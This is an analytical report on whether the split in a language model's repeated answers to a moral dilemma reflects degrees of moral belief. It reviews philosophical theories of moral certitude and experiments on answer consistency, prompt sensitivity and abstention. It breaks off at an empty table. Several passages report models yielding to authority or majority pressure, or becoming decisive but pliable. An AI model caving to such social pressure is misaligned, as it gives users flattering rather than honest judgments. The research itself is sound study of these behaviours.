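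Ridge now holds that expressivists don't have to find another feature of desire, because they can treat any credence, moral or factual, as a fact about how much a person would risk on a claim. A person can bet on a moral claim without a bookmaker who can settle it, as long as she believes something she cares about depends on the answer. If the woman believed in karma, staying with the stranger would be a bet that staying isn't wrong. The same is true if she simply wants to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Ridge admits that if we imagine her believing in karma, we may also have to imagine her having different moral credences. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, a later reply to him, says that critics have found all the earlier expressivist proposals inadequate.

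Each view gives a different account of what the model's 70/30 split could measure, even if the model answers in proportion to its certitude:

| View | What certitude is | What 70 yeses could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | Degree of belief that the act is wrong | That degree of belief |
| Improved self | Confidence about what an improved self would want | Confidence in a prediction |
| Being for | How strongly one is for blaming the act | The strength of that attitude, if it has a maximum |
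| Ambivalence | Lack of conflict between desires | The balance of the desires, but not their strength |
| Betting | How much one would risk on the claim | Nothing directly, because the measure is the risk and not the count |

If none of the expressivist accounts works, people have the same problem as language models, so this is no special reason to deny that a model has moral credences. But expressivism, unlike cognitivism, requires a model to have desire-like attitudes in order to make moral judgments. A Zen monk who wants nothing can still believe that a mountain is Everest, but if moral judgments are desire-like attitudes, neither he nor a model without such attitudes can judge anything to be wrong.

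### Theories, verdicts and choices

The woman has a credence of 0.7 in a *verdict*, that staying with the stranger is wrong. She may also have credences in moral theories. Suppose she gives 0.1 to each of seven theories on which staying is wrong, and 0.3 to one theory on which it isn't. Her credence in the verdict is still 0.7, but staying isn't wrong on the theory she finds most likely.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give an example in which the two kinds of credence favour different options. Kira is choosing her dinner and divides her credence among four theories:

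| Theory | Credence | Permissible dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 0.4 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of humans and pigs matters, but not that of clams | 0.3 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 0.1 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 0.2 | Linguine or curry |

Kira's favourite theory permits only the pie. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, with a probability of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Yet Newberry and Ord find it plausible that she should order the curry, because it is the only dish that isn't strongly objectionable under any of the theories.

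Choices can differ from verdicts even more sharply. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees has significant moral value and that it has none. Option A is permissible if chimpanzees don't matter and extremely wrong if they do. Option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a conscientious person would choose B, to avoid the risk of doing something terrible. If we asked Susan 100 times whether B was wrong, she should say yes every time, and she should still choose B every time.

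An experimenter who asks a model what the woman *should do* is therefore asking a different question from the promise question. The model could have a credence of 0.7 that staying is wrong and still consistently advise her to stay.

### One promise and three rules

Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.7 in a theory on which keeping the promise is 3 units of moral value better than breaking it. She has a credence of 0.3 in another theory, on which breaking it to help the stranger is 10 units better. We assume for now that the units are the same size on both theories.

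Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. One is to *maximise expected moral value*, which means weighting each theory's values by its credence. MacAskill and colleagues call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. Keeping the promise has an expected advantage of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and breaking it has an expected advantage of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the woman should break it. A second rule, *My Favourite Theory*, is to do whatever is permissible on the theory one finds most likely, so she should keep it. She could also choose at random in proportion to her credences:

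| Rule | How often she keeps the promise | Expected loss compared with always breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected moral value | 0% | 0 |
| My Favourite Theory | 100% | 0.90 |
| Choose in proportion to credence | 70% | 0.63 |

MacAskill and colleagues defend the first rule by comparing moral and factual risks. A driver who speeds round a blind corner will probably hit nobody, but she shouldn't do it, because she would save a little time at the risk of severely injuring someone. They think it would be strange to ignore the size of a possible wrong merely because the uncertainty is moral. They also point out that My Favourite Theory depends on how we count theories. If the woman discovered that her favourite was three slightly different theories, with credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, the theory with 0.3 would become her favourite and she would have to break the promise, although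 nothing relevant had changed.

Using expected value leads to a problem philosophers call *fanaticism*. If the woman had a credence of 0.001 in a theory on which breaking the promise was worse by 10,000 units, that theory would add 10 units against breaking it, enough to determine her choice. It might be reasonable for a model to ignore such a theory.

Proportional choice also has some support, though rarely as a lottery. Newberry and Ord imagine an internal parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If 70 delegates voted to keep the promise and 30 to break it, she would keep it 70 per cent of the time.

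The bargaining can change this result. Suppose the woman could help the stranger for half an hour and then drive on to her friend. Compared with the worst option on each theory, this compromise might be worth 2.5 units on the theory that favours the promise and 8 on the other. The lottery offers the delegates of the first theory an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 units, and those of the second 0.3 × 10 = 3. Both groups do better by voting for the compromise, so she would choose it every time. Newberry and Ord also suggest that the delegates should *believe* that a lottery will follow, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Without a compromise, the woman would then keep the promise every time. She would therefore keep it 70% of the time only if the lottery were real and the delegates didn't agree on a compromise.

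Proportional choice need not involve chance. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss donors who divide their money among charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each one. A model that followed this approach might recommend the same 70/30 division in all 100 runs. Its credences would then appear in the content of its advice rather than in how often it gave each answer.

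### Raising the moral stakes

The woman has the same credences under all three rules, yet she keeps the promise never, always or 70 per cent of the time. We can learn more by changing what is at stake. Suppose the stranger's situation gets worse in a way that matters only on the second theory, so that breaking the promise is better by x units on that theory instead of 10. If she maximises expected moral value, she will keep the promise as long as 0.7 × 3 is greater than 0.3x, which means as long as x is below 7. With a credence of p in the first theory, she switches when

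x = 3p / (1 − p)

This gives 3 for a credence of 0.5, 7 for 0.7 and 27 for 0.9. The switching point reveals her credence much as the price at which Sally stops buying tickets reveals her confidence in rain.

An experimenter could check whether a model's advice follows the same pattern while its answers to the plain question about wrongness stay the same. The advice could change just because the wording is more dramatic, so the experimenter should also raise both stakes together. If keeping the promise is better by 6 units on one theory and breaking it is better by 20 on the other, the comparison is 4.2 against 6.0, and the advice should be the same as in the original case. Following this pattern is better evidence of moral credences than keeping the promise in 70 runs out of 100. Failing to follow it is weaker evidence against them, since a person can have credences and still ignore the stakes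 by always acting on her favourite theory.

The main objection is that we may have no way to compare units across theories. If a unit on the second theory is worth only half a unit on the first, the second theory contributes only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in favor of breaking the promise, and the woman should keep it. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons often make sense. Where they don't, they propose rescaling each theory so that its values have the same variance across the options. But if we apply this to our two options alone, the gap between keeping and breaking the promise becomes equally large on both theories. The woman should then always follow the theory with credence 0.7, however bad the stranger's situation is. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids comparing units, because a theory's influence depends only on its number of delegates. Stakes can still matter if the delegates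 can trade votes on one decision for votes on another.

For an experimenter, the objection is less damaging if there is some fixed exchange rate between the theories, even an unknown one. If a unit on the second theory is worth r units on the first, the switching point becomes

x = (3/r) × p / (1 − p)

The experimenter can't calculate p without knowing r. But suppose the switching point moves from 7 to 14 after the model reads a good argument for keeping promises. Then the model's odds on the first theory have doubled, whatever r is. If no exchange rate exists, the experimenter can't make even this comparison.

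## What have experiments on repeated answers found?

Most recent language models give the same moral verdict almost every time they receive the same prompt. Splits such as 70/30 occur, but they depend on the model and how the experimenter asks, as well as the moral problem. Some experimenters have also tested, mostly with factual questions, whether confidence guides what models do.

### An early survey of 28 models

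*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models, including GPT-4, on 1,367 moral scenarios. In 687 scenarios one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. The other 680 were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who wanted to die.

Each question came in six forms, made from three templates with the two actions in either order. At a temperature of 1, the researchers sampled ten answers per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones. They defined the *action likelihood* as the total probability of all responses that choose a given action, which is the additive bridge principle applied to actions. To measure uncertainty they used *entropy*, which for two actions is

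H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when a model always chooses the same action, 1 when it splits evenly, and 0.88 for a 70/30 split.

Most models chose the common-sense action in the clear scenarios and spread their answers in the ambiguous ones. The epistemic reading predicts this pattern because harder questions should produce more even splits, and the population reading predicts it because people presumably disagree more about ambiguous cases. Even in the ambiguous scenarios, however, several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had an average entropy of about 0.7, which corresponds to an 80/20 split. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to choose the same actions. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models shared leanings.

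Averaging a model's answers over several question forms can hide where a split comes from. Suppose we put the promise question in ten wordings. If the model splits 70/30 on every wording, its uncertainty doesn't depend on the wording. If it always answers yes to seven wordings and no to the other three, the pooled answers also split 70/30, but the whole split comes from the wording. Scherrer and colleagues separated the two by calculating the average entropy within each form and the divergence between forms. Three small OpenAI models looked uncertain about the clear scenarios mainly because they gave firm but different answers to different forms, so the artefact reading fits those models best.

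The method can also count a refusal as indecision. When a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, the researchers recorded a likelihood of 0.5 for that form, the same value they would have recorded if the model had chosen each of the two answers equally often.

### Newer models vary less

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the same likelihoods, averaged over question forms. The older Llama-2-7B-Chat often gave an action a likelihood between 0.25 and 0.75, whereas the likelihoods for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.1 were mostly near 0 or 1. The paper suggests that preference training penalises non-committal replies. If so, the near-unanimous answers needn't mean that the newer models are more certain.

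The largest counts per question come from *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), which ran each version of three dilemmas 100 times on four models at a temperature of 0.7. In 302 of 576 combinations of model and version, all 100 answers were identical, though the model could still have had up to about a 3 per cent chance of giving the other answer. At the same temperature, the share of unanimous results ranged from 32.6 per cent for Mistral Large to 63.9 per cent for GPT-4o. It also varied with the moral problem, from 70.3 per cent when the choice was between many people and few to 40.1 per cent when it was between young and old. A credence should vary with the problem in this way, but the difference between models shows that the same count can't mean the same thing for all of them.

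*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models with and without extended thinking, asking for a verdict on each of 100 scenarios three times. Depending on the model and mode, the verdict changed between runs in 0 to 7 scenarios. If a model's verdicts on a scenario were truly split 70/30, three runs would disagree 63 per cent of the time, so at most about eleven scenarios probably had such a split. Some of the models ran at temperature 0, which suppresses variation.

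The models in that study also named the ethical theory behind each verdict. The theory changed more often than the verdict did, in 4 to 22 scenarios. A model can give the same verdict every time while citing utilitarianism in one run and duty in another. An experimenter who counts only verdicts would miss this, just as someone who saw only Kira's dinner orders would not learn her credences in the four theories about food.

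Rating scales produce more variation than yes-or-no questions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations rated healthcare cases ten times per condition. The most common rating accounted for a median of 63 to 84 per cent of a model's answers, depending on the question. A figure of 70 per cent means something different on a scale than on a yes-or-no question, because a model that alternates between 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale may have no doubt that someone is responsible and vary only in how responsible it rates them. Its answers would then vary in what Smith calls importance, not in certitude.

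Models also vary less than groups of people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, using 14 pairs who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People chose the less popular patient in 17.31 per cent of their responses. The models went through the series 60 times each, and their rates ranged from 0.24 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). This counts against reading a model's answers as a poll. It doesn't show that the models were overconfident, because the spread among people may reflect disagreement rather than doubt.

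A near-unanimous choice can also reverse when the test is repeated. Dickerson and colleagues reran theirs at temperatures of 0 and 2. In two of the 14 pairs, six models chose one patient in at least 83 per cent of runs at a temperature of 1, but chose the other patient in at least 90 per cent of runs at both 0 and 2. Temperature never changes which of two tokens is more likely, so something else probably differed between the runs. One possible difference is the models' earlier choices, which they could see because they answered all 14 questions in a single chat. When the models could no longer see those choices, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36 per cent of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none.

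The most recent commercial models in these moral studies are GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, in work from July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 came out after all of the studies, so none of them tested it.

### Confidence as a trait of the model

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tested 32 open models on dilemmas from the *Moral Machine*, an online experiment in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as age, number of lives and obedience to the law. They read the probabilities of the answer tokens "1" and "2" instead of counting answers, and calculated confidence as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the preferred case. This gives 0.16 for a 70/30 split and 1 for certainty.

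Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Across scenarios, most Gemma models were confident and Llama models were relatively unconfident. People in the original experiment strongly preferred saving more lives and were far less decided about whether the car should swerve, but most models were about equally confident on both. If confidence measured how hard a moral question is, the dimension should have mattered more. The result suggests that architecture and training largely determine how evenly a model's answers typically split. A defender of the epistemic reading can reply that each model might still rank individual scenarios correctly, even if training has stretched or compressed the scale.

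The paper also reports *mutual information*, calculated as

H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Researchers use a formula of this form to measure epistemic uncertainty, but they then average over different versions of a model's parameters that all answer the same question. If each version is sure of its answer and the versions disagree, the disagreement indicates missing knowledge. Kwon and colleagues mention that quantity, but they average over scenarios instead. Two imaginary models show what difference this makes:

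| Behaviour across the scenarios | H(average of p) | Average of H(p) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain every time, choosing "1" in half of the scenarios and "2" in the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Split 70/30 in every scenario | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

The model that is never in doubt gets the highest possible score, and the model that is always in doubt gets zero. So this version of mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the scenario, not epistemic uncertainty. In their results, Kwon and colleagues also describe it as measuring that dependence.

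This affects how we should interpret the main experiment by Kwon and colleagues, which used *dropout*, randomly switching off some of a model's internal connections while it answers. At a dropout rate of 0.1, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences across the nine dimensions, and seven moved further away. Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence. But the average entropy within scenarios hardly changed while the mutual information rose, so the models were on average about as sure of each answer as before. Perhaps the noise weakened a fixed habit, such as favouring whichever case comes first, so that the content of the scenario counted for more. To measure epistemic uncertainty, the researchers could hold one dilemma fixed and see how much the answer changes from one random dropout to the next.

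### Labels and order

The Moral Machine format makes it easy to mistake such habits for moral views. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an earlier study that used this format. In that study, the larger group, the pets and the older people each appeared about three times as often under "Case 1" as under "Case 2", so a model that simply tended to answer "Case 1" would seem to prefer saving larger groups, pets and older people.

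Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and then altered the prompts in ways that should make no moral difference. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53.2 per cent of the answers from Llama 2 7B and 19.8 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Swapping the order of the two cases changed 78.2 per cent of Mistral 7B's answers. Some answers would have changed on a rerun anyway, because the temperature was 0.6. But if a model chooses between two answers at random, two runs disagree at most half the time, so chance can't explain the figure for Mistral, which must mostly have been choosing by position, regardless of which case was there.

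This is good evidence for the artefact reading in small, older models. The 70B model was more consistent, though it still changed 11.3 per cent of its answers when a request to respond in one word was reworded as a question about whether it could. Oh and Demberg don't report how many answers would have changed if the prompt had stayed the same, so some of these smaller changes may be due to sampling.

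### The same conflict, told differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured what happens when a post is left unedited. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Four models judged each post at a temperature of 0.4, which in most cases makes a model's likeliest verdict more frequent. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say there was too little information.

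For 200 of the posts, the researchers sampled 15 verdicts from each model and calculated the entropy, divided by its maximum for five options. On this scale, a 70/30 split scores 0.38 and a single odd verdict among 15 scores 0.15. The table shows each model's average, along with how often its verdicts changed:

| Model | Average entropy | Three identical runs disagree | Verdict changes after a surface edit | Verdict changes after a shift of viewpoint |
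|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | not given | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

A surface edit removed an inessential sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. These edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that this falls largely within the models' ordinary inconsistency, which they put at 8.3 per cent. But this comparison understates the edits' effect, because the 8.3 per cent counts a post whenever any of three runs disagrees, while each edited post was run only once and compared with the most common of the three original verdicts. If a model varies by chance between two verdicts, a single new run differs from the most common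 one only a third to two thirds as often as three runs disagree among themselves. Chance alone would therefore change about 3 to 6 per cent of verdicts, so irrelevant details seem to have a small effect of their own.

Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect. A separate model rewrote each post either in the third person, about "the main person", or in the first person without the forum's slang. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts, covering every kind of alteration, and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. But 24.3 per cent of verdicts changed. The labels for the verdicts also changed, from the forum's abbreviations to phrases such as "Main_At_Fault", so the narration may not be the only cause. A credence about who is at fault shouldn't depend on the narration or the labels. Still, about three quarters of verdicts stayed the same, which would be surprising if the answers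 had nothing to do with the conflict.

The way the researchers asked for the verdict mattered about as much. On 100 unaltered posts, 22.8 per cent of verdicts changed when the researchers asked for the explanation first, and 22.5 per cent changed when they moved the same instructions into the system message, which is separate from the user's message. Agreement between such structured protocols is 67.6 per cent in the paper's abstract but between 71 and 78 per cent in its detailed results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. On any of these figures, at least a fifth of the verdicts depended on the protocol.

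Moving the instructions and asking for the explanation first can both change the verdict, but a change is more damaging to the epistemic reading when only the instructions have moved. A person who has to explain herself first may notice something and legitimately revise her credence, whereas moving the instructions gives the model nothing new to think about. Reasoning before answering didn't make the verdicts much more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols for 69.2 per cent of texts with extended thinking and 67.8 per cent without it.

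### Are the varied answers also the fragile ones?

If a split in a model's answers reflects doubt, a small alteration should change the verdict more easily when the split is more even. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this by correlating the entropy of a model's answers to a post with how often the altered versions changed the model's verdict. The abstract gives correlations between 0.37 and 0.71, but those in the results section are lower, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

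The lower correlations are safer because they come from a method that keeps the two measurements apart. The researchers took the entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted changes of verdict against run 1. They don't say how they calculated the higher correlations, but using the same runs for both measurements would inflate the figures. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict in 14 of 15 runs, and the odd one happens to be the reference. That run would raise the entropy and also make nearly every altered version look like a change of verdict.

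Even the lower rates of changed verdicts partly reflect sampling. At an entropy of 0.4, roughly a 65/35 split between two verdicts, the researchers' statistical models predict a changed verdict for 35 to 55 per cent of altered versions. But if we reran the original post, the new verdict would differ from the reference about 45 per cent of the time, so the alterations added little to chance variation for these posts. At an entropy of 0.05, chance would change only about 3 per cent of verdicts, yet the predicted rate is 15 to 25 per cent. Verdicts that hardly vary between runs can therefore still depend on how the post is presented, so a lopsided count is weak evidence of a robust opinion.

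The epistemic reading gets some support from which kinds of verdict changed most often. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed in 54.0 per cent of the altered versions, compared with 8.9 per cent for verdicts that blamed the other party. Blame is presumably harder to assign in the no-fault cases. But the models blamed the other party in more than half of all posts, so part of the difference may come from a tendency to return to their usual answer.

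### Does stated confidence go with the counts?

*Don't Pick a Winner* found that hedged factual answers were right less often than unhedged ones. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5 reported less confidence in its moral ratings where people disagreed more. Neither result shows whether a model sounds less sure on questions where its verdict varies between runs.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide indirect evidence by counting words such as "clearly" and "perhaps" in the models' explanations. Rewriting a post in the third person made the explanations slightly more confident, even though it changed more verdicts than any other alteration. The tone of the explanations seems to have followed the style of the post.

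Reasoning traces give more support to reading answer frequencies as degrees of belief. The researchers looked for passages in which a model re-examined its view, for instance by making the best case for the side it was about to blame. When such passages appeared under all three structured protocols, the model's three verdicts matched 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when they appeared under none. Different models also tended to reconsider on the same posts. This resembles the hesitation that Schwitzgebel expects of someone with low confidence, and neither a mixed strategy nor a pure artefact would obviously produce it. But some of the hesitation was superficial. QwQ-32B used the most hedging words in its traces, yet it rarely reconsidered in a way that could have changed its verdict.

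To compare answer frequencies with stated confidence directly, an experimenter would need to run the same moral question many times and record the model's stated confidence each time. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* collected a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with every verdict, but three runs per scenario are too few to estimate how often a model gives each answer. Questions that a model answers the same way in every run don't help much, so the experimenter would first have to search for questions on which its answers vary.

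### Declining to answer

Confidence should also influence whether a model answers at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this with four-option questions that have a correct answer. Models answered each question, then rated how likely they were to be correct on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma 3 27B's confidence predicted whether it would abstain when given the option. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test of decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others, cites further experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal confidence and thereby influenced whether it abstained. This influence on abstention is part of the causal role that a functionalist looks for.

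The moral evidence is weaker. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin to decide who gets the kidney, people chose it regularly and models very rarely. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. If a model's answers were nearly unanimous because it was confident, it would also have little reason to choose the coin, so the result is compatible with the epistemic reading. The result is harder to reconcile with a deliberate mixed strategy, because a model using one could have chosen the coin flip.

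The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, including decisions to flip the coin. The models learned to flip the coin often, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompts described the patients but not the person whose decision the model had to predict. Still, the experiment shows how training can create a certain rate of indecision without tying it to the cases that people find hard. Training could produce a 70/30 split in a model's answers in the same way.

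Models withhold moral judgment more often when the prompt doesn't require a label. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's structured prompts always included the label "Not enough information", yet in two of the three protocols models withheld a verdict on only 0.2 and 2.0 per cent of unaltered posts. When the researchers sent the post with no instructions, 21.0 per cent of the replies contained no verdict. That figure may be too high, because the program that classified the replies chose "no verdict" more often than human readers did. A reply with no verdict may also only give advice, which is different from asking for a missing fact. To test whether a model seeks information when it is unsure, an experimenter would have to let it ask questions and check whether it asks more about the posts on which its verdicts are split.

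Penalties for wrong answers are harder to introduce on moral questions than on factual ones. On a factual question, an experimenter can announce that a wrong answer loses three points and a correct one gains one, and a model should answer only if its confidence is above 75 per cent. A moral question has no answer key, so the experimenter could only describe the harm a mistaken verdict would do. But how bad it is to condemn an innocent act is itself a moral question, and the model may be unsure about that too. Neither the kidney study nor the Reddit study offered bets.

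### How verdicts respond to pressure and evidence

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added single sentences to their posts that might reasonably affect a judgment. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" and similar remarks raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Sentences in which the narrator insisted on being in the right raised it by 1.9 points. In one post, a man whose girlfriend got anxious from caffeine questioned her request for Earl Grey tea. When his closing question about whether he was at fault became "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

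These shifts go in a sensible direction, since defensiveness can be a sign that someone is in the wrong. They suggest that the models respond to what the sentences mean, which the simplest version of the artefact reading doesn't predict. But such additions changed only 10.8 per cent of verdicts, not much more than the 7.5 per cent for surface edits. An experimenter who saw a single verdict change couldn't tell whether the cause was the new evidence or just the fact that the text had changed.

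Pressure from others can change even confident answers. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) nudged nine models towards an answer by citing an authority or a majority. Among answers with a baseline confidence above 0.9, models went along with strong nudges 41.2 per cent of the time on moral questions and 19.3 per cent on factual ones. This comparison covered seven of the models and was exploratory (p = 0.078). If the difference holds up, a moral answer with a probability of 0.9 is less stable than a factual answer with the same probability. That wouldn't necessarily refute the epistemic reading, because a high credence can still be easy to change, and deferring to an expert can be reasonable. But it would undermine the idea that the two probabilities measure the same kind of state.

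Training can also make a model more decisive without making it firmer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training models to argue about moral dilemmas while rewarding themselves made them decisive but pliable. Someone who looked only at answer frequencies would see a more lopsided split and might conclude that the models had become more certain, but their readiness to give way suggests that they had not.

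Most of these experiments record only whether a verdict changes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) instead tracks how a model's probabilities shift across a scale from 1 to 7, using 78 dilemmas and eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max. This method can detect a change from 70/30 to 60/40, which would usually not show up in a single verdict. The paper's running example, whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others, is close to the promise question.

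A shift in the right direction is still weak evidence that a model updates correctly. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds of a claim are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An experimenter can fix this ratio for draws from an urn with known contents and check whether a model moves from 0.7 to the right number. Nobody knows the ratio for a philosophical argument about promises, so we can't tell whether a model that moved from 70 to 80 yeses has updated too much or too little.

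### Do the answers to opposite questions fit together?

Scherrer and colleagues, and Oh and Demberg, swapped the order of two options. This is a limited check of whether a model's frequencies for and against a claim add up to 100 per cent. If a model chooses one option 70 per cent of the time when it comes first, it should choose the other 30 per cent of the time when the order is swapped. A model that always picks the first option would choose each option 100 per cent of the time when it comes first, so the two figures would add up to 200 per cent.

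Swapping the order doesn't test whether a model handles denial correctly, because both prompts contain the same two sentences. Testing that would require asking in separate runs whether breaking the promise is wrong and whether it is permissible. If the true shares of yes answers were 70 and 30 per cent, chance alone could move their measured sum up to 13 points away from 100 with 100 runs of each question, or up to 4 points with 1,000.

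The choice of dilemma also matters. *Consistency Is Not Validity* uses a logic program to check that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of 185 candidate dilemmas passed. If the model has to choose one duty when asked "Which duty should she fulfil?", the percentages of answers for each duty should add up to 100. When the model is asked about each duty separately, "Would it be wrong to neglect this duty?", the percentages of yes answers don't have to add up to 100. Some philosophers think that a person in a real dilemma does wrong whatever she does, and a model whose answers matched this view in every run would answer yes for both duties without contradicting itself.

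## What pattern of behaviour would make answer frequencies degrees of moral belief?

Most experiments on repeated answers look at one sign of confidence at a time, such as whether a verdict changes after rewording or whether a model declines to answer. To decide whether a 70/30 split in answers is a credence, we need to know which signs should occur together. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for belief. The standards were written for states inside a network, so they need some adapting before we can apply them to counts of answers.

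### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, a state by which the network marks a claim as true, as false or as likely to some degree. They look inside the network because they think its behaviour reveals too little. A model can't collect its winnings from a bet, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. But researchers can inspect and alter all its internal states. The four standards are:

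- *Accuracy.* On questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation should mostly be correct, because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well.
- *Coherence.* The representation should roughly obey the rules of probability and give a sentence and its paraphrase the same value. It should also cover combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
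- *Uniformity.* One method of reading the representation should work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use.

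Each standard can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and meeting only one is not enough. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included sentences with "not".

Coherence alone is also not enough to make answer frequencies degrees of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" can pass a coherence test as well as "this is true" can. The problem is worse for frequencies, because if everyone in a population has consistent yes-or-no opinions, the shares of people who hold each opinion obey the probability rules exactly. A model that merely reproduced those shares would look like a perfectly coherent believer.

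*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) used probes to test all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across subjects, and steering a large model's internal activity along the direction a probe had found changed the model's behaviour reliably. These results make it more plausible that large models have belief-like states, but they don't connect those states to how often a model says yes.

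### Accuracy without an answer key

Herrmann and Levinstein leave disputed claims, such as "humans have free will", out of accuracy tests, although they are interested in models' beliefs about them. They compare the problem to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where we would start with whether there are chairs in the room rather than with monetary policy. The promise question is as disputed as free will, so the accuracy standard has to change before we can apply it to that question.

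We can still require a model to be accurate about moral cases that hardly anyone disputes, and about the facts of a disputed case, such as who promised what to whom. For disputed moral judgements, the best replacement for accuracy seems to be *reasonableness*, meaning here that the model's answers move in the direction a consideration supports. Herrmann and Levinstein reject reasonableness as a general standard, because it is harder to test than truth and because they think true beliefs explain success better. But they allow that it may suit models trained on specially chosen data, and they note that Lewis's principle of charity is closer to reasonableness than to accuracy.

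Anyone who grades reasons has moral views of their own. An experimenter can reduce this problem by using considerations that both sides of a moral disagreement accept. Someone who cares only about consequences and someone who thinks promises matter for their own sake may disagree about whether breaking the promise is wrong, but they can agree that breaking it is easier to justify if the friend has since found three other helpers.

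### A profile for the promise question

Two recent papers turn the standard of use into tests of behaviour. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the patient. They require a reported belief to be *action-guiding*, so that choices shift systematically as the reported probability rises. It should also be a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once we know the reported probability, the decision provides no further information about whether the patient has the condition. If the decision does provide more, it reflects information missing from the reported probability. They found gaps of this kind, but the gaps were small in the strongest models.

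Nobody can test sufficiency this way for promises, because the test needs a correct answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a method that doesn't need one. They infer a single hidden degree of belief from some of a model's answers about a case, then check how well that degree predicts the model's other answers about the same case.

The table combines these ideas into six conditions. This combination and the tests on the promise example are this report's own synthesis. The last column shows which parts of each condition come from published work.

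| Condition | Test | Result that would count against a credence | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
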